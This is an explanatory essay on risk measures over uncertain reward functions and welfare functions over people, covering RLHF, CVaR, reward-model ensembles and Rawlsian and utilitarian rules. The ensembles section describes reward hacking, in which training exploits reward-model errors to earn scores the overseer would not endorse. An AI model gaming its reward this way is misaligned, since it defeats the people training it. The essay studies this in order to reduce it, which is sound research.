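# Risk measures over uncertain reward functions and welfare functions over people

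## A table of policies and outcomes that can be read in two ways

A risk measure is a formula that turns an uncertain prospect into a single number, usually giving extra weight to bad outcomes. A welfare function turns the well-being of many people into a single number, and many give extra weight to the people who are worst off. Economists have long known that the two often share the same mathematics. AI researchers now use risk measures when they do not know exactly what a system's users want, and welfare functions when the users want different things. In both cases, the choice of formula helps determine how the system behaves.

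### Policies, rewards and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores. A policy sets the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt, the actions are its possible replies, and the policy is the language model itself. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training shifts the policy towards actions with higher numbers.

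A designer can write down the reward function for chess, but nobody can write one down for replies to a person who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two such replies. One bluntly tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other is warm and starts by acknowledging that the situation is stressful. Most people would prefer one of the two, but few could state the rule behind their preference.

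Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids the difficulty because people only have to compare answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good human-written answers. They then show annotators pairs of model outputs, record which one each annotator prefers, and fit a reward model, a network that scores answers so that the scores predict the recorded choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert now treats it as one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still the part in which developers fit a model to human preferences.

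The step from choices to scores usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, the probability that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The formula uses only gaps, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good.

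### Uncertainty and disagreement

Developers can't observe the reward directly, so they infer it from noisy choices, using far less data than went into the language model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings, and the models' scores for the same reply to the question of who created Superman varied widely. That spread probably understates the uncertainty, since all ten models will share any mistakes in the comparisons they were trained on.

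Ignoring the spread can lead to bad results. In a toy problem with three possible answers, Banerjee and colleagues gave the worst answer the least reliable score. A policy that used the scores without adjustment had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking an answer at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that discounted unreliable scores. They built the example to show the danger, so the figures don't estimate how often it arises in practice.

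Comparisons can also conflict because people want different things. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday chatbot prompts and asked them to choose among four answers, three of them curated to express different values. Preferences centred on the balanced answers, but in every country a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with security or self-expression. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. When answering in English, almost all the models expressed secular, self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

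One of their illustrations is the message "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. Collecting more comparisons will not reveal which reply is correct, because each is correct for some users.

The standard Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent this. As Liu and colleagues point out, using it amounts to assuming that all annotators share one set of preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further, claiming that a reward model fitted to pooled choices cannot distinguish unanimity from an even split. That seems too strong, because unanimous choices produce a wide gap in scores, while an even split produces a gap near zero. But the scores do not distinguish an even split from indifference. If half the annotators badly want the spiritual reply and half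 badly want the secular one, the two replies get the same score, as they would if nobody cared.

Pooling is also a collective decision, and it can commit developers to a voting rule they never intended or debated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work showing that common ways of learning from preferences amount to a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

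Pluralistic alignment is the effort to build AI systems that serve people who want different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defined three versions of it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An "Overton" system sets out the range of views that people hold. A steerable system answers faithfully from a stated standpoint, such as one that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility. A distributional system gives each answer about as often as the population would, so a view with 30% support appears in about 30% of replies.

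Whichever version a developer wants, Wu and Bodhwani say the developer must name the people whose preferences define success. They illustrate why with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall figure of 50%.

### The payoff table

Decision theorists lay out a choice under uncertainty as a table. In the umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the rows are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home, and the columns are rain, with probability 0.6, and no rain, with probability 0.4. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The probability-weighted average is 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, so a person who chooses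 the option with the higher average takes it.

A payoff table for an AI system has one row per policy. Its columns can be reward hypotheses, which are candidates for the true reward function, each with a probability. Each cell then shows how good the policy is if that column's hypothesis is correct. For example, the ten reward models that scored the Superman answer would be ten columns.

The columns can also be people. Each cell then records how well the policy serves that person, and a column's weight is a share of the population instead of a probability. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) starts from a set-up like this, in which each annotator has their own reward function and two annotators can rank the same pair of behaviours in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

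Buchak (2017) makes the correspondence explicit in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. She compares a gamble that gives a short and difficult life on heads and a long and happy one on tails with a society in which Alice has the first life and Bob has the second. "The role played by states in decision theory", Buchak writes, "is played by individuals in social choice theory", which studies how to combine many people's interests into one verdict.

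Here is an invented table with ten columns, each with a weight of one tenth. Higher numbers are better.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Columns 3 to 10 (each) | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Policy B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Policy C | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 5 |

The mean is 90/10 = 9 for A and (5 + 8 + 72)/10 = 8.5 for C. A rule that maximises the mean chooses A. Maximin, the rule that chooses the policy whose worst column is best, chooses B. Neither rule chooses C, although C is only half a point behind A on the mean and one point behind B on the minimum. Rules between these two extremes can choose C. One such rule is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over a policy's worst columns, which make up a set share of the total.

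Suppose the columns are hypotheses about which of ten reward functions is right, and a developer thinks each is equally likely. Choosing A gives a one in ten chance of a worthless system and a nine in ten chance of a superb one. Only one hypothesis is true, so if it isn't column 1, nobody ever gets the zero in that column. Moving from A to B is like buying insurance, because the same party gives up four points in nine of the cases and gains six in the tenth.

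If the columns are people instead, policy A involves no gamble, because one person is certain to get nothing and nine are certain to get 10 each. The arithmetic of moving to B is unchanged, but no one is now insuring themselves. The move takes four points from each of the nine people, 36 in all, and gives six to the person who had nothing.

New information also affects the two cases differently. Enough further comparisons could convince a developer that a reward hypothesis is false, and the developer would then remove its column. Learning more about a person can correct the numbers in that person's column, but the person stays in the table. The invented table also assumes that a 10 in one column is worth as much as a 10 in any other, which is a large assumption when the columns are people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if utility only measures each person's own preferences,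 nothing justifies treating Alice's 10 as equal to Bob's.

### Research that mixes the readings

Researchers do not always distinguish between hypotheses and people. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) train a policy against a probability distribution over reward functions, which they intend to cover both uncertainty about the objective and variation in human judgement. For each reward function, their method counts only the best of several answers drawn from the policy. In the simplest case they analyse, m equally weighted reward functions each reward a different single answer, and the best policy gives each of those answers with probability 1/m.

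That is a sensible hedge for a developer who is unsure what one user wants and can show the user several answers. It looks less attractive when the m reward functions belong to m people who each see one answer, since each of them gets the answer they want only one time in m. (A policy that always gave the same answer would please one person every time and the rest never, with the same average.)

The experiments by Banerjee and colleagues can also be read in two ways. Their training formula keeps the language model closer to its starting behaviour on answers whose scores have a high variance. In one experiment the variance came from an ensemble of ten reward models. In others the researchers prompted language models to stand in for a diverse population and return a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value, with a wider range where people would disagree. They took the midpoint of the range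 as the true reward.

A midpoint is a natural guess when the scores are noisy measurements of one quantity, but it is an odd choice when the public is divided. If half the readers score a poem at 20 and half at 80, no reader gave it the "true" reward of 50. Keeping the model near its starting behaviour wherever people disagree may not be neutral either, because the default answers of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned heavily towards one set of values.

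In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) start from the preferences of a group of people. They look for a set of weighted reward functions such that, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer each answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 30% of annotators prefer the spiritual reply, the reward functions that prefer it should have a combined weight of 0.3. A column here is a coherent viewpoint that may not belong to any actual person because, as they acknowledge, infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same percentages once the annotators' identities are gone.

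### From shared formulas to shared reasons

Economists moved between the two readings long before RLHF. In September 1970, the *Journal of Economic Theory* published an article by Atkinson on comparing income distributions and another by Rothschild and Stiglitz on comparing risky prospects. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, trace four decades of research back to that issue and explain that, because the two problems share a structure, economists could use results from one in the other. For example, moving some of a gamble's middling outcomes towards the extremes while keeping the average fixed makes the gamble riskier. The reverse change to incomes is a transfer from richer to poorer, which makes the distribution more equal.

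Theorems can move across in this way because their proofs don't depend on what the columns stand for, but arguments for adopting a formula often do. The economist John Quiggin, whom Buchak discusses, studied a theory of choice under risk in which people give some outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. If people overweight small chances of very good and very bad outcomes, and society ranks policies as these people would rank gambles over whose place in society they will occupy, then society will favour policies that benefit the very rich and the very poor. Quiggin saw "no reason" why the weights for risky choices should also be the weights for social ones. If the weights reflect misjudged odds, as he interpreted them, this is hard to dispute, because misjudging odds is no reason to help the rich. Buchak replies that such weights can express a reasonable attitude to risk instead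 of a mistaken belief, and she uses this to argue for a particular welfare function.

The same formula serves both readings, but a reason for using it in one may not carry over to the other. A developer who picks policy B because column 1 might be the true reward function is responding to her own ignorance. She may not have the same reason, or one as strong, when column 1 is a person who will certainly get nothing under policy A. The case for protecting that person may also have no bearing on how cautious she should be when column 1 is a hypothesis.

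## Conditional value at risk when the reward function is uncertain

A developer who doesn't know which of ten reward functions is right may find maximizing the mean, which leads to policy A, too risky and maximin, which leads to policy B, too cautious. Financial engineers developed risk measures to help banks and insurers with a similar problem, deciding how much money to hold against future losses. AI researchers have since applied one of these measures, conditional value at risk (CVaR), to uncertainty about rewards.

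### The edge of the tail and the average inside it

Start with a tail share q, the fraction of the total probability that counts as the bad end. Value at risk (VaR) is the outcome at the edge of that tail: the highest number that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − q. CVaR is the average outcome inside the tail. (Many papers state α = 1 − q instead, so α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5%.)

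When q = 15%, policy A must reach a value with probability at least 85% for that value to count towards its VaR. Nine of A's ten columns contain a 10, so it reaches 10 with probability 90%. Its VaR is therefore 10, and the zero in column 1 has no effect. The worst 15% of A consists of column 1 and half of another column, so its CVaR is (0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × 10)/0.15 = 3.33.

The column has to be split because A's outcomes are discrete. CVaR is often defined as the average of all outcomes no better than the VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions, where no single outcome has positive probability. For A, that average would include all ten columns and give the wrong value, 9.

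VaR measures where the worst losses begin, but not how large they get. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024) gives the example of earthquake damage in greater Vancouver over the next 50 years, using 100,000 possible values for the total loss. The worst 10% of these values begin at 4.39 billion Canadian dollars, but they average 28.92 billion and the largest is 373 billion.

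VaR can also discourage hedging. Royset imagines splitting a million dollars between two independent investments, each of which loses two dollars per dollar invested with probability 10% and otherwise gains one. With q = 10%, VaR is best when all the money goes into one investment. CVaR is best with an even split, which cuts the chance of losing two million dollars from 10% to 1%.

CVaR gives these values for the three policies:

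| Tail share q | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 15% | 3.33 | 6 | 6 | B and C |
| 30% | 6.67 | 6 | 7.33 | C |
| 50% | 8 | 6 | 8 | A and C |
| 100% | 9 | 6 | 8.5 | A |

At q = 100%, the tail is the whole table, so CVaR is the mean. At q = 10% or less, column 1 fills the tail, so CVaR is the minimum. In between, CVaR weights columns by their rank from worst to best. For q between 10% and 20%, C's CVaR is 8 − 0.3/q, which equals B's constant 6 at q = 15%. Above 20%, C's CVaR is 9 − 0.5/q and A's is 10 − 1/q, and these are equal at q = 50%. So B has the highest CVaR below 15%, C between 15% and 50%, and A above 50%.

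### Computing CVaR without sorting the columns

Sorting ten columns is easy. It is harder when a computer is searching over millions of policies, because each policy can put the columns in a different order. An equivalent formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, avoids the sorting:

CVaR(X) = max over σ of { σ − (1/q) · E[(σ − X)₊] }

Here X is the policy's outcome in a column drawn at random according to the weights, E is the weighted average over columns, and σ is a trial threshold. The shortfall below the threshold, (σ − X)₊, equals σ − X when X is less than σ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by q converts the average shortfall over all columns into an average over the tail.

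For policy C at q = 15%, a threshold of 5 has no shortfall, so the formula gives 5. A threshold of 8 has a shortfall of 3 in column 1, which averages 0.3 over the table, so the formula gives 8 − 0.3/0.15 = 6. A threshold of 9 gives 9 − 0.5/0.15 = 5.67. The maximum is 6, as in the table.

The best threshold σ is the VaR. Raising σ by a small unit adds that unit to the first term and subtracts (1/q) times the probability of falling below σ, measured in the same units. The gain exceeds the loss until that probability reaches q.

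Royset describes another way to read the same number. Mr. Averse trusts the stated probabilities but dislikes risk, so he ranks options by CVaR. Ms. Ambiguous doesn't mind risk but distrusts the probabilities, so she computes each option's average under the worst reweighting that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/q. They always get the same result. For C at q = 15%, Ms. Ambiguous can raise a column's weight from one tenth to at most two thirds. She puts two thirds on column 1 and the remaining third on column 2, and gets (2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 8 = 6.

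### Learning a cautious policy from demonstrations

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied CVaR to uncertainty about the reward function. In imitation learning, a system watches someone perform a task and has to work out what to do, even in situations the demonstrator never entered. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the demonstrator's reward function and then optimises it, but infinitely many reward functions can usually explain the same demonstration. Earlier methods mostly optimised for the average of the candidates, the most probable one or the worst one. Brown and colleagues present their method, BROIL, as the first in imitation learning to directly optimise a policy for a balance between the average and CVaR.

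The method begins with a probability distribution over reward functions. If there are demonstrations, Bayesian updating gives more probability to reward functions under which the demonstrator's choices make sense, while allowing for occasional mistakes. The updated distribution is called the posterior. The method then draws N reward functions from it, and each becomes a column in the payoff table with weight 1/N.

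Each policy needs a score in every column. The obvious score is its expected return, the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards discounted. Brown and colleagues write ψ for the score and choose the policy that maximises

λ · E[ψ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR(ψ)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. At λ = 1 only the mean counts, and at λ = 0 only the tail does. With q = 10% in the table of A, B and C, B wins when λ is below about 0.29, A wins when it is above about 0.91, and C wins in between.

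The search over policies reduces to a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that computers can solve efficiently. The programme replaces action probabilities with variables u(s, a), each the expected discounted number of times that the system takes action a in state s. The return under a reward function r is the sum of u(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in u. One set of constraints requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals.

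The shortfall term is the only part that isn't linear. The standard way to make it linear is to replace it in each column i with a new variable zᵢ that must be at least 0 and at least σ − ψᵢ. Larger values of zᵢ lower the objective, so the solver makes each one as small as the constraints allow, which is the true shortfall. The solver finds u and σ together, and dividing u(s, a) by the total visits to state s gives the policy. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Finding the policy with the best VaR, however, is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

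### Two experiments with BROIL

The first experiment used a prior distribution over costs and no demonstrations. A factory machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and set α = 0.99, so the tail contained the worst 20.

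The policy that maximised the mean never replaced anything. The policy that maximised CVaR sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail. Randomising can be a sensible hedge here, because the hypotheses under which neglect is ruinous aren't necessarily the ones under which parts are expensive. (Randomising between A, B and C wouldn't help, because no policy does worse in any other column than in column 1.) Only 20 of the 2,000 samples were in the tail, so a fresh draw might have changed the details of the most cautious policy.

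The second experiment used a small grid of white and red cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. The single demonstration was a path to the exit that stayed on white cells, which suggested that red was worse than white but not by how much. The path started far from the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set α = 0.95, so the tail held the worst 100.

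Policies were scored either by absolute return or by regret, measured as the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function. With λ = 0, the policy based on absolute return took a shortcut through a red cell, while the one based on regret avoided red cells completely.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a detour crosses six white cells, while the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red. Under the first hypothesis, the penalty is 5 for each white cell and 6 for each red cell. Under the second, it is 1 for white and 10 for red.

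| | Detour | Shortcut | Demonstrator (six white cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, first hypothesis | −30 | −16 | −30 |
| Return, second hypothesis | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| Return minus demonstrator's, first hypothesis | 0 | +14 | 0 |
| Return minus demonstrator's, second hypothesis | 0 | −6 | 0 |

The shortcut has the better worst case in absolute return, at −16 against −30 for the detour, but subtracting the demonstrator's return as a baseline changes the worst cases to −6 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour, which makes the detour safer. The subtraction removes losses that the demonstrator would also have suffered, so the main remaining risk is the danger of red cells. Which route counts as cautious therefore depends on the baseline, and choosing a baseline is partly a choice about values.

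BROIL did better than two older methods, one risk-neutral and one designed for the worst case. But Brown and colleagues compared them on the posterior samples themselves, without specifying a true reward function. This comparison tests whether the optimiser finds the trade-off it was built to find, but provides little evidence about whether the posterior was accurate.

### Larger problems

The linear programme needs a list of states and a model of how actions lead from one state to another. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their version runs the current policy and scores the same runs under every sampled reward function, which takes extra computation but no extra runs. It finds σ by trying each of the N scores in turn, then adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the reward functions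 on which the policy currently scores at or below σ.

In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up rubbish in a white area and stay out of a grey border. The only evidence about the reward was three comparisons between runs that a person had steered by hand. With the cautious method, the robot collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other methods. It collected 1.6 with a method that used the same kind of posterior but optimised its mean.

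Caution improved ordinary performance here because the average reward function was misleading. The preferred runs had spent a lot of time in the white area, so the average reward function rewarded being there about as much as picking up rubbish. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised time in the white area, so a policy that also had to do tolerably well under those couldn't rely on staying there. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of λ for this task, 0.8, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward would have to guess λ.

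The experiments also included a method that applies CVaR to the variation in results between runs under a single reward function. It collected 1.1 pieces. Using CVaR this way protects against bad luck but not against having the wrong objective.

Very small values of λ could hurt performance. In a navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0 did worse on both the mean and the tail than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that the hard cutoff at σ is the cause, because it makes reward functions jump in and out of the tail as the policy changes. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied CVaR to a posterior over both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions.

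### Ensembles of reward models

In language-model training, the usual substitute for a posterior is an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The main danger is reward hacking, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes as behaviour that earns the measured reward in a way the person in charge would not endorse. Training favours answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Harder training exploits more of these errors. If the reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them wrongly scores highly may get a low score from another.

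Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁, …, Rₖ for an answer:

- **Mean:** (1/k) · (R₁ + … + Rₖ)
- **Worst case:** the smallest of R₁, …, Rₖ
- **Variance penalty:** the mean minus c times the variance of the scores, where c is a number the developer chooses

With c = 0.5, the variance penalty would give 4.5 to policy A, 6 to B and 7.78 to C.

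Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement to label the training data for ensembles of five smaller models. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. With noisy labels, the mean eventually selected answers that the large model rated worse, while the two cautious rules did not. All three rules beat single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from using an ensemble, regardless of the rule.

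When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, the cautious rules reduced the problem but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance was worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, after working with human-labelled data. Ensembles helped, particularly when their members were pretrained separately. In one summarisation test, the summaries chosen using such an ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, though it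 did slightly better than them with smaller models on one task.

Some errors remained under every rule because all the reward models shared them. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy removed their numbers. If every column of the payoff table contains the same mistake, no weighting of the columns can correct it. The experiments by Coste and colleagues could not reveal such errors in human labels, because the model that judged the results had also supplied the labels.

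Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so one reward model's scores may all be 100 points higher than another's. The higher-scoring model would then never supply the minimum, however low it ranked an answer. To prevent this, they added a training term that pushes each pair of scores towards a sum of zero.

Taking the minimum for each answer is also harsher than taking the worst case in the payoff table. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0 and 10, and another scores them 10 and 0. The policy averages 5 under either model, so its worst case is 5. But the minimum for each answer is 0, so the policy's average under the ensemble rule is 0. The rule guards against a reward function that scores both answers 0, which neither model does. The same approach is also used in direct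 preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over the rewards implied by several trained policies.

### An adversary who pays to be pessimistic

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three ensemble rules are limits or approximations of a single formula. Imagine an adversary who wants the reward to look as low as possible. The developer believes that column i has probability pᵢ and outcome Xᵢ. The adversary can replace the probabilities p with any others, Q, but has to pay for the change. The price is 1/β times the relative entropy between Q and p:

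KL(Q‖p) = sum over i of Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/pᵢ)

Relative entropy is zero when Q equals p and grows as they move apart. The value of a policy is what remains after the adversary has done their worst:

V = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/β) · KL(Q‖p) }

where E_Q is the average under the adversary's probabilities. To solve this, define a particular set of probabilities that favours bad outcomes:

Q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(−βXᵢ)/Z, where Z = sum over i of pᵢ exp(−βXᵢ)

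Taking logarithms gives log pᵢ = log Q*ᵢ + βXᵢ + log Z. Substituting this into the relative entropy makes the terms in X cancel, and the quantity in braces becomes

(1/β) · KL(Q‖Q*) − (1/β) · log Z

The second part doesn't depend on the adversary's choice. The first is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. So the adversary chooses Q*, and the result is the entropic value:

V = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βX)]

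(Hahami and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.)

As β approaches 0, the penalty for changing the probabilities grows without limit, so the adversary leaves them alone and V approaches the mean. As β grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, the adversary moves all the weight to the worst column, and V approaches the minimum. For small β, V is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance, which is the variance penalty with c = β/2. This formula is exact if the outcomes are normally distributed. Policy A has the highest entropic value when β is below about 0.1, B when it is above about 2.3, and C in between.

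The approximation can be very inaccurate when the distribution isn't normal. With c = 2, the variance penalty gives policy A a value of 9 − 2 × 9 = −9, although no column contains a negative value. The corresponding entropic value is about 0.58.

This adversary, like Ms. Ambiguous, reweights the columns to find a bad average. Ms. Ambiguous can change the weights without penalty up to a fixed limit, which is why CVaR has a sharp cutoff at σ. The adversary here is penalized for every change, so the weights shift smoothly. Javed and colleagues tried the entropic value in the hope of more stable training, but got results similar to those with CVaR. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for distributions with very heavy tails, where estimates of the entropic value become unstable.

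They also derive a mirror image of the formula, (1/β) · log E[exp(βX)], from a Bayesian argument with no adversary. This version is never lower than the mean, so uncertainty makes an answer look better. Uncertainty about a reward is therefore not enough to justify pessimism. The justification also depends on believing that optimisation will exploit the reward model's errors and that the errors that matter most are overestimates.

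### Calibration and overcaution

All of these rules take their probabilities from the posterior or the ensemble, and small errors there can reverse a decision. Suppose the correct probability for column 1 is 1% instead of 10%, and columns 3 to 10 share the difference. At q = 15%, policy A's CVaR then rises from 3.33 to 9.33, while C's rises to 8.07 and B's stays at 6, so A goes from clearly the worst of the three to the best. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) similarly warns that, in the search for designs with a low risk of large losses, a wrong statistical model of the losses can lead to inaccurate CVaR estimates and poor decisions.

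Ensembles give only a rough idea of the probabilities. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an ensemble of five typically misestimates the variance by about 71%. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and a Bayesian method, and found that none was consistently best. The results depended more on the size of the underlying model and on whether it had already been tuned for judging answers than on the method. The estimates were reasonably well calibrated on a standard benchmark, meaning that the predicted probabilities roughly matched how often people preferred each answer. But the study did not test them during reinforcement learning, where they would be needed. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, and optimisation can push a language model's answers far from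 that data.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism improves the selection of the best of several answers, but in a setting that its authors call a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language. Another form of caution, common in methods that train on a fixed dataset, is to keep the model close to its starting behaviour, on the assumption that this makes later training safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that this assumption can fail, and that more conservative early training can lead to more reward hacking once the model learns from its own new answers.

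Even with good probabilities, a developer can make a system too cautious by choosing too small a tail. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway, and a robot that won't cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava. They think the right amount of caution depends on the job. A car should slow down for an unknown object in the road, but a vacuum cleaner can probably carry on over an unknown pattern on the carpet.

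## Welfare functions: utilitarian, Rawlsian, prioritarian and rank-weighted

When the ten columns of the payoff table are people, each policy is a list of ten levels of well-being. A gives one person 0 and nine people 10, B gives everyone 6, and C gives one person 5, one person 8 and eight people 9. Welfare functions rank these lists. They differ in how much extra weight they give to a gain for a badly-off person, and in what makes someone count as badly off. Some also require much more precise comparisons between people than others.

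### The sum, the minimum and the tie-break

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's well-being:

W = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Here xᵢ is the well-being of person i, and n is the number of people. When the population is fixed, the sum ranks policies the same way as the mean, so A ranks first under this rule.

The idea behind the rule is that a benefit matters equally whoever gets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) states this as a condition: when one person gains, another loses and nobody else is affected, the larger change always determines whether the outcome is better or worse. Any impartial rule that looks only at well-being and meets this condition must be utilitarian. Such a rule favours taking four points from the person who has 5 under policy C to give five points to someone who already has 9.

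Maximin looks only at the lowest number:

W = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

Maximin again chooses B. It favours any change that raises the minimum, however slightly, no matter how much everyone else loses. Under policy C, for example, raising the worst-off person from 5 to 5.1 would justify cutting the other nine to 5.1. Maximin also seems to require the medical procedures that the economist Arrow (1973) imagined in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, which keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces the rest of the population to poverty.

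Maximin also ignores gains to everyone except the worst-off. Suppose policy D gives one person 6 and the other nine 10 each. Maximin ranks it equal to B, although D is better for nine people and worse for nobody. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off people under each policy, then the third if those are also equal, and so on. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, gives the example of (6, 6, 2) and (55, 5, 2). The lowest numbers are equal and the next lowest are 6 and 5, so leximin prefers the first list despite the 55 in the second. There are no ties to break between A, B and C, so leximin also chooses B.

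Leximin ranks lists of welfare levels, but no function that gives each list a single number can reproduce the ranking, which makes leximin awkward as a training objective. It is also as extreme as maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a group of people with a serious chronic illness, one of whom, Darsh, also gets headaches. A pill can either stop Darsh's headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill, even if there are thousands of others.

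### Rawls's difference principle

Machine-learning papers often call a minimum over users or groups "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first edition 1971) defends a more specific rule, the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged members of society. For example, Rawls considers the gap in prospects between people born into the entrepreneurial class and those born into the class of unskilled labourers. The principle allows this gap if narrowing it would leave the labourers worse off. This could happen if entrepreneurs' better prospects encourage innovation that helps everyone, but Rawls takes no position on whether they do.

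Rawls applies the difference principle to primary goods rather than well-being. These goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, are useful for almost any plan of life. He does not ask how much satisfaction people get from them, because he assumes that people can adjust their aims to their situation. A society must first secure equal basic liberties and then fair equality of opportunity before it applies the principle, and it may not trade either of them for higher incomes for the worst off.

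Rawls's "least advantaged" are a social group, such as unskilled workers or everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, rather than the single worst-off individual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later stressed that he meant people who take a full part in social cooperation and have needs within the normal range. He left care for people with serious disabilities to other principles, which many critics thought was a mistake.

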